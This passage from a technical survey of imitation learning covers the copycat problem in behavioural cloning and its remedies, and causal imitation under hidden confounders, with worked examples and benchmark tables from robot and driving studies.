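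Codevilla and colleagues (2019) described the inertia problem in CARLA, a driving simulator that became the usual test for it. Their policies received the car's speed as an input. In the recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped for a while, so the policies learned to stay still at zero speed and often never set off again after stopping. The researchers partly countered this by also training the network to predict the speed from the image.

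### Measuring the copying

Wen and colleagues (2020) test for the problem in other policies by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's runs. If the clone copies its previous actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

On all six simulated robots tested, the clone's actions were easier to predict from previous actions than the expert's were. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. On a humanoid, the expert's error was 38 times the clone's. Clones tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward on the robots where this ratio was largest. One cloned walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones controlling the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move.

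This diagnostic has a weakness, because a policy's actions can be predictable even when it isn't copying its previous action. A robot that has fallen over and lies still is easy to predict, whatever made it fall. If the expert's actions are partly random and the clone reproduces only their average, the clone will also look more predictable than the expert.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a more direct test that intervened on the input, like switching only the brake light in a recorded frame. They took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy rightly kept driving, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one. The car then appeared to be standing still, though the road ahead was the same. A plain cloned policy with access to past frames switched to stopping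 in 41% of these cases.

### Making copying less attractive

The remedy from 2020 removes information about the past action from the network's internal features. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ predicts the action from them. A third network $D$, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action from the same features, and the encoder learns to make it fail:

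$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)-\alpha\,\ell(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\big].$$

The adversary also receives the correct current action $a_t$. Without it, the encoder would have to remove all information about $a_{t-1}$. Because the two actions are usually almost equal, this would also remove most of the information the decoder needs. When the adversary has $a_t$, the encoder is trained to remove only the information about $a_{t-1}$ that $a_t$ does not already provide. The full method also adds a term that limits the total information in the features.

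Wen and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose velocities they had hidden, so the policy needed at least two observations. The reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780, and from 820 to 1,250 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 1,336. On the humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert. The inputs in these tests were lists of joint positions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the gains with camera images were not yet significant.

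The 2021 method leaves the network alone and changes the weights in the loss. A small network first learns to predict the expert's actions from past actions only. Frames where it fails are likely to be the ones where something in the scene made the expert change course, and they get more weight:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t f\big((\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t)^2\big)\,\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde o_t)-a_t\big)^2,$$

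where $\psi$ is the small network, $f$ an increasing function and $\tilde o_t$ the recent frames. In the traffic-light example, a weight of 3 on the ten switching frames changes the odds of a switch from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99. A reading that the light has changed then raises them to 147 to 99, so following the light becomes the better rule. Too much weight does harm, because ordinary frames then hardly count. Some policies trained that way couldn't even stay in their lane. Mislabelled frames are another danger, since past actions don't predict them either.

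Chuang and colleagues' method splits the network in two. One part receives the past frames and learns to predict the *change* in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. The other part receives the current frame together with the features $m_t$ that the first part has learned, and predicts the action itself. The reasoning is that $m_t$ should carry as much information as possible about the next action beyond what the previous one already gives, which is the conditional mutual information $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$. Writing $r_t$ for the change in action,

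$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t,a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so predicting the change well makes the whole bound larger. A barrier also stops the loss on the action from altering $m_t$, since otherwise the shortcut could come back through training.

Both papers used CARLA's benchmark with dense traffic. The table shows the number of successful episodes out of 100, and the last column comes from the 2022 paper.

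| Method | Speed given (2021) | Speed hidden (2021) | Speed hidden (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Cloning with past frames | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Random dropout of past frames | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on action changes | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Predicting the change in action | – | – | 52.0 |
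| DAgger, 120,000 or 150,000 expert labels | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

Past frames hurt the policy only when it also received the car's speed. Speed was apparently most of what a single image lacked, so once the policy had it, the extra frames added little except a way to copy the previous action. When speed was hidden, past frames helped a great deal even though the policy still copied, and the remedies for copying recovered more of the frames' value. The common finding that history hurts therefore depends partly on how much the current observation already contains.

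In the 2021 paper, with speed hidden, the policy trained on the weighted loss had a lower *unweighted* error than plain cloning, on both the training data and held-out frames. Plain cloning minimises the unweighted error directly, so its training had not found the best available solution. In the dispute over what causes these failures, this fits Spencer and colleagues' suspicion that poor optimisation is partly responsible.

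The 2022 method got the best score, but the explanation for its success is less certain. When Chuang and colleagues trained the history part to predict the previous action, which it was meant to leave out, the policy still succeeded in 47 episodes, 13 more than plain cloning with past frames and only 5 fewer than the full method. Much of the gain thus seems to come from keeping the two parts separate. The replaced-history test does favour the full method, which stopped unnecessarily in 16% of cases, compared with 23% for the weighted loss and 41% for plain cloning.

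### What a policy loses with its past actions

The previous action is sometimes useful, but all these remedies treat it mostly as a nuisance. On Hopper, adversarial removal raised the error on held-out expert actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095. Some of that rise was intended, because copying had kept the error low, and the reward went up. But the adversary can't distinguish copying from legitimate use of the previous action. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, a controller that used only the features for the change in action failed every episode, so those features are useful only alongside the current image.

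Past actions matter most when the current scene doesn't determine the next action. Suppose half of the demonstrations go round a box on the left and half on the right. A policy with no record of which side it took may switch sides halfway through the turn and hit the box. In other tasks the current image doesn't show how much has been done, as when a robot has to add exactly two scoops to a bowl that already contains some. Remedies that suppress history make both kinds of task harder.

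### Too little dependence on the past

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) applied a version of the 2020 diagnostic to policies that received 16 past observations. It found signs of copying in policies trained by ordinary regression, but not in diffusion policies. The diagnostic divides the error in predicting the expert's actions from the previous action by the same error for the learned policy's actions. A ratio above 1 points to copying. The regression policies had ratios above 1 on three simulated tasks, as in the older work, while the diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

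Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse past actions, but the ratio doesn't quite show that. A diffusion policy draws a new random sample each time it plans, so two successive samples may follow different plans. The jump between them makes the actions hard to predict even if the policy has used its whole history.

Past-token prediction, the reverse of the 2020 remedy, trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones, so its features must retain the past actions. At run time, the policy can also draw several candidates and keep the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. The training change brought the ratio close to the expert's. On four real-world tasks that need memory, the average success rate was 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but without the extra prediction almost never succeeded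 on three of the four tasks.

Later tests have been less favourable. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, ran four memory tasks on a real two-armed robot and obtained these success rates:

| Task | Current frame | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Selected key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
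| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Past-token prediction helped in tasks where past movements reveal which stage the robot has reached. Past movements don't reveal this in the drawer search, because the arm pulls back the same way after finding an empty drawer as after fumbling a grasp. Policies given plain history showed something close to the old copycat behaviour. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes moved as if dropping a handful when its gripper was empty.

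Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations contain few histories with mistakes. They tested this explanation on a simulated robot that had to type a fixed seven-digit code. An extra loss trained the network to output how many buttons it had pressed, which is what the task requires it to remember. Its count became more accurate on the expert's runs, but on the policy's own runs the accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had presumably learned to count from cues that hold only when nothing goes wrong, such as the time elapsed.

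The Big Picture Policies method gives the policy the current frame plus a few past frames that mark an event, such as a drawer opening. A separate vision-language model selects these past frames, so a fumbled attempt and a clean one produce the same record. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to respond, which is too slow for some decisions, and it sometimes reports a successful scoop when the hand was empty.

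### How much of the problem is data and architecture

More demonstrations help, as expected if coverage is the problem. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that as demonstrations were added, plain history first got worse on the mug task but eventually caught up with their method. The fullest study of this is *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which covers close to 200 diffusion policies with up to 80 past observations in simulation. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from. Although this requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, but did better with 48.

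With little data, the policies failed mostly at pushing. When a long-history policy did push the block back, it usually chose the correct side. A similar task with grasping needed only 12 demonstrations, probably because a grasp that is a centimetre off still holds. So the long-history policies seldom lacked memory, but the extra inputs had made pushing harder to learn.

A network that kept past frames separate and let the action generator attend to each of them performed better than one that merged them into a single long vector. A common transformer design failed so badly in the longer settings that Agarwal and colleagues think this explains earlier reports of collapse, including those of Torne and colleagues. All the plain long-history policies that Agarwal and colleagues tested already predicted past actions, and some still failed. They found that part of the benefit credited to past-token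 prediction came from freezing an image encoder trained on short histories. Sobol Mark and colleagues instead found that freezing the encoder substantially hurt performance, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

The old pattern still appears in these experiments. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut on a peg, with 50 demonstrations and the merged-vector design, longer histories lowered both training and held-out error but also lowered the success rate. That comparison used one training run per setting. Agarwal and colleagues also report the best of several saved versions of each policy, chosen by its success when run rather than by held-out error. For small datasets, they suggest varying the history length during training, which improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 over the best plain version, depending on the task.

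VLA designers are also cautiously adding history. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) found that eight frames of the robot's own joint and gripper state helped, but much longer raw histories eventually made control worse. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends adding history only when the task needs it, and compressing it. Some recent designs deliberately feed in past actions. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) uses them as memory, because similar views recur at different stages of a task. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) supplies about one second of past actions and adds small random errors to them during training, because the actions a robot executes never exactly match the demonstrated ones.

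### A drone and driving planners in 2026

Recent systems still fail this way. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames to imitate a planner that flew a simulated drone through forests. The policy's inputs include the last velocity command, and it generates short sequences of velocities with a method closely related to diffusion. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 missions.

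Lee located the fault by swapping inputs between frames. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the policy's command by 0.01 metres per second. Replacing the last command changed it by 0.85 and brought it close to the other frame's action. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on the measured velocity in the same way. A first round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1%, but a second round did worse. Removing inputs, randomly hiding them and putting extra weight on action changes did not improve on the first round. These are simulations with one training run per recipe, so small differences between recipes mean little, but the swap test clearly shows that the cloned policy relied mainly on its last command.

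Lee's policy and those of Torne and colleagues all generate actions from noise, so doing that isn't enough to prevent copying. The difference more likely comes from the policies' inputs. Lee's drone received its last command as a plain number within about 0.02 metres per second of the right answer, and few images of a forest predict the right answer that well.

Much of the published evidence on self-driving can't show whether a planner is just repeating its previous action, because the usual scores come from recorded drives. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), earlier work showed that scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of these recordings, depend mainly on the car's own motion and hardly change when the planner's perception of the road is removed. A planner that just continues the current motion can therefore look competent.

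Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Not All History Helps*, found on nuScenes that giving the planner one frame of its own earlier plans worked better than giving it two or four. They argue that an old plan misleads when the car starts to brake or pull away, and their planner learns when to discount it. This is sensible, but they compared the planners on recorded drives, and planners that take past motion as input need closed-loop tests. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) ran such tests in photorealistic simulators and found a large gap between scores on recorded drives and closed-loop scores for planners based on diffusion and similar methods, though it didn't isolate how much of that gap comes from copying the previous action.

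## When the expert sees or is affected by something the imitator cannot observe

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian was always in the camera's view, so a better network or more varied recordings could fix the policy. Neither would help if the driver braked for a siren and the recorder stored only video. The siren is a hidden confounder, like how full the cups were in the example where the operator lifted them slowly.

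*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* sorts hidden confounders by whether the expert knows about them. It writes the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded state. The term $u^o_t$ is information that the expert uses and the recording lacks, such as the siren. The term $u^\varepsilon_t$ is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the learner observes. The paper's example is an airline. Its staff set profit margins with seasonal demand in mind, while fluctuating operating costs, unknown to them at the time, shift both the ticket price and the profit. A data set of prices and profits contains neither the demand nor the costs.

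A learner should try to recover the demand, because the staff acted on it, but should not reproduce the effect of the costs, which nobody chose.

### A vehicle in gusty wind

Suppose a driver keeps a vehicle in the middle of a lane. Let $x_t$ be its distance to the right of the centre. At each step the driver steers back half of that distance, and each gust $w$ pushes the vehicle sideways for two steps in a row. The recorder stores the total sideways movement as the action:

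$$a_t = -0.5\,x_t + w_t + w_{t-1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t.$$

The gusts are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A cloned policy fits $a = bx$ by least squares, and the driver's own rule is $b=-0.5$. But the gust $w_{t-1}$ has already moved the vehicle once and is still pushing. The position therefore has a covariance of $\sigma^2$ with the current wind. Its variance works out at $4\sigma^2$, so with unlimited data the clone learns

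$$b = -0.5 + \frac{\sigma^2}{4\sigma^2} = -0.25.$$

The clone steers half as hard as the driver. When the vehicle is on the right, the wind is on average still pushing it to the right, and the fit attributes that push to the driver. When the clone drives, the wind still pushes the vehicle, and the variance of the position doubles to $8\sigma^2$. More recordings only make the estimate of the wrong value more precise. Held-out error doesn't reveal the problem, because the clone predicts part of the wind and so has a lower squared error than the driver's true rule, $1.75\sigma^2$ against $2\sigma^2$.

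### When a causal graph permits imitation

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives conditions under which a learner can match an expert despite hidden variables. The analysis requires a causal graph of the task, supplied in advance, that includes those variables. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the reward, which the learner need not observe. The expert's performance is imitable if the recordings determine a policy $\pi$ for which $P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$ in every world that the graph allows.

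For a single action, this is possible exactly when the learner has some set of inputs $Z$ with

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \ \text{ in } \ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}},$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the graph without the arrows that leave $X$. Deleting those arrows removes the action's own effect on the reward, so any remaining dependence between the two comes from common causes. If $Z$ accounts for all of it, a policy that samples its action from $P(x \mid z)$ does as well as the expert. Ordinary cloning is the special case in which the learner has all the expert's inputs.

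**An impossible case.** A drone films a highway from above and records the cars' positions and speeds, $Z$. The driver of interest also watches the tail light $L$ of the car in front, which the drone can't see. The light matters to the reward too, so the graph contains the path

$$X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y.$$

No recorded variable lies on that path, so no choice of inputs can block it. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical version in which the right action depends on a fair coin toss that only the light reveals. The driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. From above, the driver's actions look random, so the clone chooses between the actions with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy that relies on $Z$.

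If the light influenced the driver but not the reward, copying from $Z$ alone would succeed. A missing sensor can also be harmless when other inputs supply the same information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner without a microphone. The traffic around the car determines when a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on all sides can infer the horn from the traffic and match the driver. Without the side camera, the learner earns 0.5 where the driver earns 1.

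"Not imitable" means that no policy is guaranteed to work in every world with that graph. In a given world, the light may hardly matter, or the recorded probabilities may be enough to identify a policy that works. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable. The expert succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that copies the expert's action frequencies succeeds about 70% of the time, but one that always takes a certain action matches the expert's 82%. The learner can find that action because the recordings show how the action changes the intermediate variable and how that variable changes the outcome.

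### An input to leave out

The criterion also implies that an extra input can ruin a policy that would otherwise match the expert. In an example from Tagor and colleagues, a robot can take an exposed route, which always succeeds in calm weather and always fails in wind, or a sheltered one, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time. The expert therefore has no reason to prefer either route and takes whichever it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time.

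The imitator doesn't know which way it is facing. It has a compass that indicates the right route in calm weather and the wrong one in wind. With $O$ for the direction the robot faces, $W$ for the compass and $U$ for the wind, the relevant path is

$$X \leftarrow O \rightarrow W \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y.$$

The compass is a collider, a variable influenced by two others, here facing and wind. Facing and wind are independent overall but dependent among recordings with the same compass reading. In recordings where the compass indicated the exposed route, the expert took that route only in calm weather, when the compass was right, and took the sheltered route only in wind. The expert knew nothing about the wind, yet it succeeded in 90% of these recordings. A clone that copies the expert's proportions takes the exposed route three times in five regardless of the wind, and succeeds 66% of the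 time.

| Policy | Success with the training wind (25%) | Success with more wind (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Copy the expert's frequencies, ignoring the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Copy the expert's frequencies for each compass reading | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always follow the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Always take the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |

A policy trained to minimise prediction errors learns to follow the compass, because that is the most accurate deterministic prediction of the expert's route. In the training wind, this lowers its performance by about six percentage points, which an engineer could mistake for noise. When the wind picks up, the policy takes the exposed route in two thirds of the windy cases.

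Zhang and colleagues tested a similar structure on modified highway recordings. The extra input was the braking of a car on the left. Its driver reacted to the hidden tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. The distance between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 without the extra input and 0.2937 with it.

### Several actions in a row

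Most tasks need more than one action, and checking each action separately is not enough. Kumor and colleagues construct a counterexample from two fair coins, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The expert's first action, $X_1$, copies $U_1$. The expert then observes $Z$, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and its second action, $X_2$, copies $Z$. The reward is 1 if $X_1 + X_2 + U_2$ is even. The expert always earns it because each coin enters the sum twice. The imitator has to choose $X_1$ without knowing $U_1$, and $Z$ alone doesn't reveal $U_2$, so its expected reward can't exceed 0.5.

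An older criterion for sequences of decisions, the sequential backdoor, accepts this graph. Kumor and colleagues' version works backwards from the last action. At each action $X_i$, it redraws the graph with all later actions already following the imitator's policy. It then requires one of two things:

- the chosen inputs $Z_i$ make $X_i$ independent of $Y$ once the arrows out of $X_i$ are gone, as in the single-action test; or
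- $X_i$ no longer influences $Y$ at all.

The second option covers mistakes that a later action makes harmless. An imitator that has to guess its first action can still match the expert if its second action relies on a measurement the guess didn't affect. If the second action relies on the state the guess produced, the mistake affects the reward. Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is necessary and sufficient, and their algorithm finds suitable inputs in polynomial time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* uses examples to show that this criterion and the older one are different conditions, so passing one is no substitute for passing the other.

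The coin examples are worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of four small graphs and cloned the expert in every model. In a graph where a later action can make up for an earlier guess, the average gap in expected reward was 0.04% when cloning from the right inputs and 0.26% when cloning from all of them. In a graph where imitation is impossible in general, the average gap when cloning from all inputs was only 0.19%. So a graph can show that a bias is possible, but the size of the bias depends on how strong the hidden influences are.

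### Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

Many policies now receive the whole history of a run, including their own past actions. This should help when the expert knows something that stays fixed throughout the run, because the history may reveal it. But the actions in the history mean different things in training and at test time.

Suppose a panel has two buttons, and only one is correct in a given run. The expert knows which and presses it 90% of the time. After each press, a lamp lights with probability 0.75 if the press was correct and 0.25 if it was wrong. A sequence model learns from many recordings to predict the expert's next press.

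In the recordings, a press on the left is evidence that the left button is correct, by 9 to 1. A dark lamp after that press is evidence against it, by 3 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 3 to 1 in favour of the left button, which is the right conclusion when the expert made the press.

Now suppose the model chooses the buttons. It presses left, more or less at random, and the lamp stays dark. Its own press gives no information about the panel, so the odds for the left button should be 1 to 3. The model still applies the odds it learned from the expert and gets 3 to 1, so it presses left again with probability 0.70 instead of 0.30. Each further failure triples its odds. After five failed presses, its predictions imply odds of 243 to 1 for the left button, while the correct odds are 243 to 1 against it.

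Ortega and colleagues named this kind of error a delusion in 2021. As Tagor and colleagues summarise their result, a sequence model draws wrong inferences when it treats its past actions as observations instead of interventions. It infers the hidden context $c$ from its actions $a$ and the feedback $o$ using $P(c \mid a, o)$, when it should use $P(c \mid do(a), o)$. The behaviour resembles the copycat problem, but here the model has fitted the recordings correctly and predicts the expert perfectly.

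Training on the model's own presses with expert labels, as DAgger does, corrects the error because those presses carry no information about the panel. After a failed left press, the expert's label is "left" 30% of the time, and the model learns that probability. Swamy and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result for contexts that the learner can't observe. If the context stays fixed during a run, training on the learner's own runs (on-policy) can recover the expert's behaviour in the long run, while training only on the expert's recordings (off-policy) can leave the policy repeating its own past actions.

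The phrase "in the long run" matters because the learner still needs informative feedback. If the lamp lit equally often for both buttons, the learner could never find the right one, however much it practiced.

### Earlier history as an instrument

The wind has a different remedy, which needs only the recordings. An instrumental variable is one that is related to the input but independent of the noise, and that affects the action only through the input. In the vehicle example, the position two steps earlier qualifies. It helps determine where the vehicle is now, but it dates from before the two gusts that are now pushing. Dividing its covariance with the action by its covariance with the current position gives

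$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_t, x_{t-2})}{\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t-2})} = \frac{-0.75\,\sigma^2}{1.5\,\sigma^2} = -0.5,$$

which is the driver's rule.

Swamy and colleagues introduced this approach to imitation in another 2022 paper, *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, with two algorithms, DoubIL and ResiduIL. In their setting, as in the vehicle example, each disturbance enters two successive actions, and the expert has no private information.

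*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* extends the approach to cases with both kinds of hidden confounder. Its method is called DML-IL. Let $h_t$ be everything recorded up to and including the state $s_t$. The best the learner can aim for is the action the expert would intend on average given that history, $\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t,u^o_t)\mid h_t]$. Cloning from the history learns something else:

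$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u^\varepsilon_t \mid h_t].$$

The last term is the part of the wind that the history makes predictable. To remove it, the method assumes that the noise has a limited horizon, so that $u^\varepsilon_t$ is independent of the noise $k$ steps earlier. The history up to step $t-k$ then carries no information about the current noise, and averaging over all continuations of that history gives the moment condition

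$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

DML-IL first trains a model that generates possible continuations from $h_{t-k}$. It then looks for a policy whose average action over those continuations matches the average recorded action. It must average the error before squaring it, because squaring the error on each recorded step separately would be behavioral cloning.

The guarantee for a task of $T$ steps is

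$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi_h) \le T^2\big(c\,\epsilon\,\nu_k + 2\delta\big),$$

where $J$ is now expected reward and $\epsilon$ is the error in meeting the moment condition. The factor $\nu_k$ measures how large an error in the policy can hide behind a small $\epsilon$, and $c$ depends on the shape of the noise. The term $\delta$ covers whatever the history fails to reveal about the expert's private information. More data can reduce $\epsilon$ but not $\delta$.

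The factor $\nu_k$ grows with $k$ because older history is a weaker predictor of the present. In the vehicle example, the current position has a correlation of 0.375 with the position two steps earlier, and this halves with each further step. At ten steps it is about 0.0015, so the estimate would need a very large number of recordings.

The tests used 40 expert runs of 500 steps each, on a simulated version of the ticket-pricing problem and three simulated robots. The robots had to follow a changing target speed that the recordings left out. On the pricing task, cloning with or without history earned little more than random actions. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer seasonal demand, and DML-IL earned the most. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL's advantage on pricing nearly disappeared, because history that old revealed little about current demand.

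These conditions were favourable because the noise satisfied the method's assumptions by construction, and on the robots the experimenters rescaled the recorded positions by the hidden target speed so that the history would reveal it. Even so, two other algorithms for solving the same moment condition failed to learn good policies on the four-legged Ant robot, so a correct condition does not guarantee that training will find the policy that satisfies it.

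### Confounded mazes

Tagor and colleagues, whose cloned maze agents were an earlier example of drift, ran the largest test of graph-based imitation so far. Their Ant robot walks through a maze in a hidden, gusty wind. The expert knows which way its body points, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind deflects. In the humanoid version, ground tremors replace the wind, and the imitator has an unreliable vibration sensor instead of the robot's velocity. At test time, the wind and tremors follow a different distribution from the one in the demonstrations.

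Applying the sequential criterion to a whole run of 2,000 steps took 4.1 hours and produced lists of inputs that grew with time. Tagor and colleagues therefore apply it to a short window (10 steps for the Ant and 2 for the humanoid), which takes seconds. They prove that using a short window is valid if hidden influences reach no further back than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step. In both tasks, the criterion excludes the unreliable sensor.

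They then combine the selected inputs with four learning methods. Two of them, SQIL and IQ-Learn, are new to this setting. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for every recorded expert step and 0 for the policy's own steps, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn learns a value function whose implied reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour. Both train in the simulator for up to two million steps. The table gives success rates as percentages.

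| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Cloning, selected inputs | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| GAIL, selected inputs | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL, selected inputs | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| IQ-Learn, selected inputs | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Cloning, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
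| GAIL, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SQIL, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In the Ant mazes, leaving out one sensor made the difference between total failure and nearly matching the expert's success rate. The choice of learning method mattered more as the mazes got harder. The large humanoid maze provides little evidence either way because even the expert rarely got through.

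The size of the effect depends on how much the wind disturbs the compass. Tagor and colleagues repeated the Ant tests with 15% of the original disturbance. In the medium maze, GAIL did slightly better with the compass than without it (80.5% against 76.6%), and IQ-Learn did almost as well (80.7% against 82.5%). Cloning still did much worse with the compass (47.7% against 80.6%). At half the original disturbance, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored zero with the compass. In the large maze, even the weakest disturbance did serious harm, as the best method with the compass reached 21.2% and the best without it reached 51.8%.

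GAIL withstood moderate disturbances in the medium maze best, still succeeding 38.4% of the time with the compass at 85% of the original disturbance. It is also the only one of the four methods that learns purely from fresh runs of its own policy, which fits Swamy and colleagues' result about on-policy training. But its training budget allowed it more practice, so the comparison doesn't show why it did better.

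The theory doesn't fully cover these mazes. The hidden body orientation affects both the expert's actions and the outcome, so exact imitation isn't possible in general, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge. They use the criterion as a rule for choosing inputs, and the results suggest that it works well here. An engineer who knew that the compass would be unreliable at test time would have made the same choice without the criterion.

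### Where the graph and the noise length come from

Recordings alone are not enough to answer either question. Kumor and colleagues call a graph a fundamental requirement, and the user has to supply it. If the graph is missing an arrow, for example from the wind to the compass, the criterion can allow an input that it should exclude. Ordinary testing would not reveal the error. In Tagor and colleagues' experiments, when the wind followed its training distribution, policies with and without the compass earned nearly the same returns, and some did better with it.

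An engineer therefore has to consider what else could change each sensor's reading and whether that also affects the outcome. This is feasible for a compass or a vibration sensor, but harder for a camera image, because nobody can draw a causal diagram with an arrow to each pixel. Experiments can also help. For example, running a fan beside the robot would show whether the compass reacts to wind, without retraining the policy.

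An upper bound on the noise horizon is enough, because any history older than the true horizon is also a valid instrument. The instrument gets weaker if the guess is too high, and the bias returns if it is too low. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* tested low guesses when the true horizon was 10 steps. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert without noise.

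| Assumed horizon | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In HalfCheetah, reward held up under a moderate underestimate and then fell by half between 6 and 5, whereas in ticket pricing, performance got steadily worse. The drop-off point probably depends on the task, so these figures can't be used to set a safe margin for a different task.

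Statistical tests can expose some bad choices. In the vehicle example, the positions two, three and four steps earlier should all give an estimate near −0.5, and disagreement would suggest that the noise lasts longer than assumed. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. If a steady crosswind blew throughout each run, at a different strength each time, the vehicle would settle at an offset where the driver's steering exactly cancelled the wind. The recorded sideways movement would then average zero wherever the vehicle settled. Estimates from very old positions would therefore agree on a value near zero, wrongly implying that the driver doesn't steer.

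The noise must also affect the action additively. The paper argues that this is reasonable for wind acting on a drone and for costs measured in money, but often false in healthcare. If a gust changed how strongly the steering responded, the moment condition would fail, whatever the horizon.

The confounder is often easier to deal with while recording. A wind gauge makes the gusts an ordinary input, and storing the steering command separately from the vehicle's movement keeps the wind's push out of the action the policy copies. An operator who works only from the robot's own camera images can't react to a siren or glance at something outside the frame. They can still act on what they remember, such as which cups they filled.

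## How robot policies respond to changed cameras, objects and backgrounds

Robustness benchmarks change one thing about a scene, run the policy and count successes. These tests require no causal graph and no knowledge of what the policy has learned, so they have become the main evidence of how brittle robot policies are. But the success rate alone doesn't show whether a policy failed because it relied on a feature irrelevant to the task or because the changed scene required something it had never learned.

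### Ten demonstrations of a single scene

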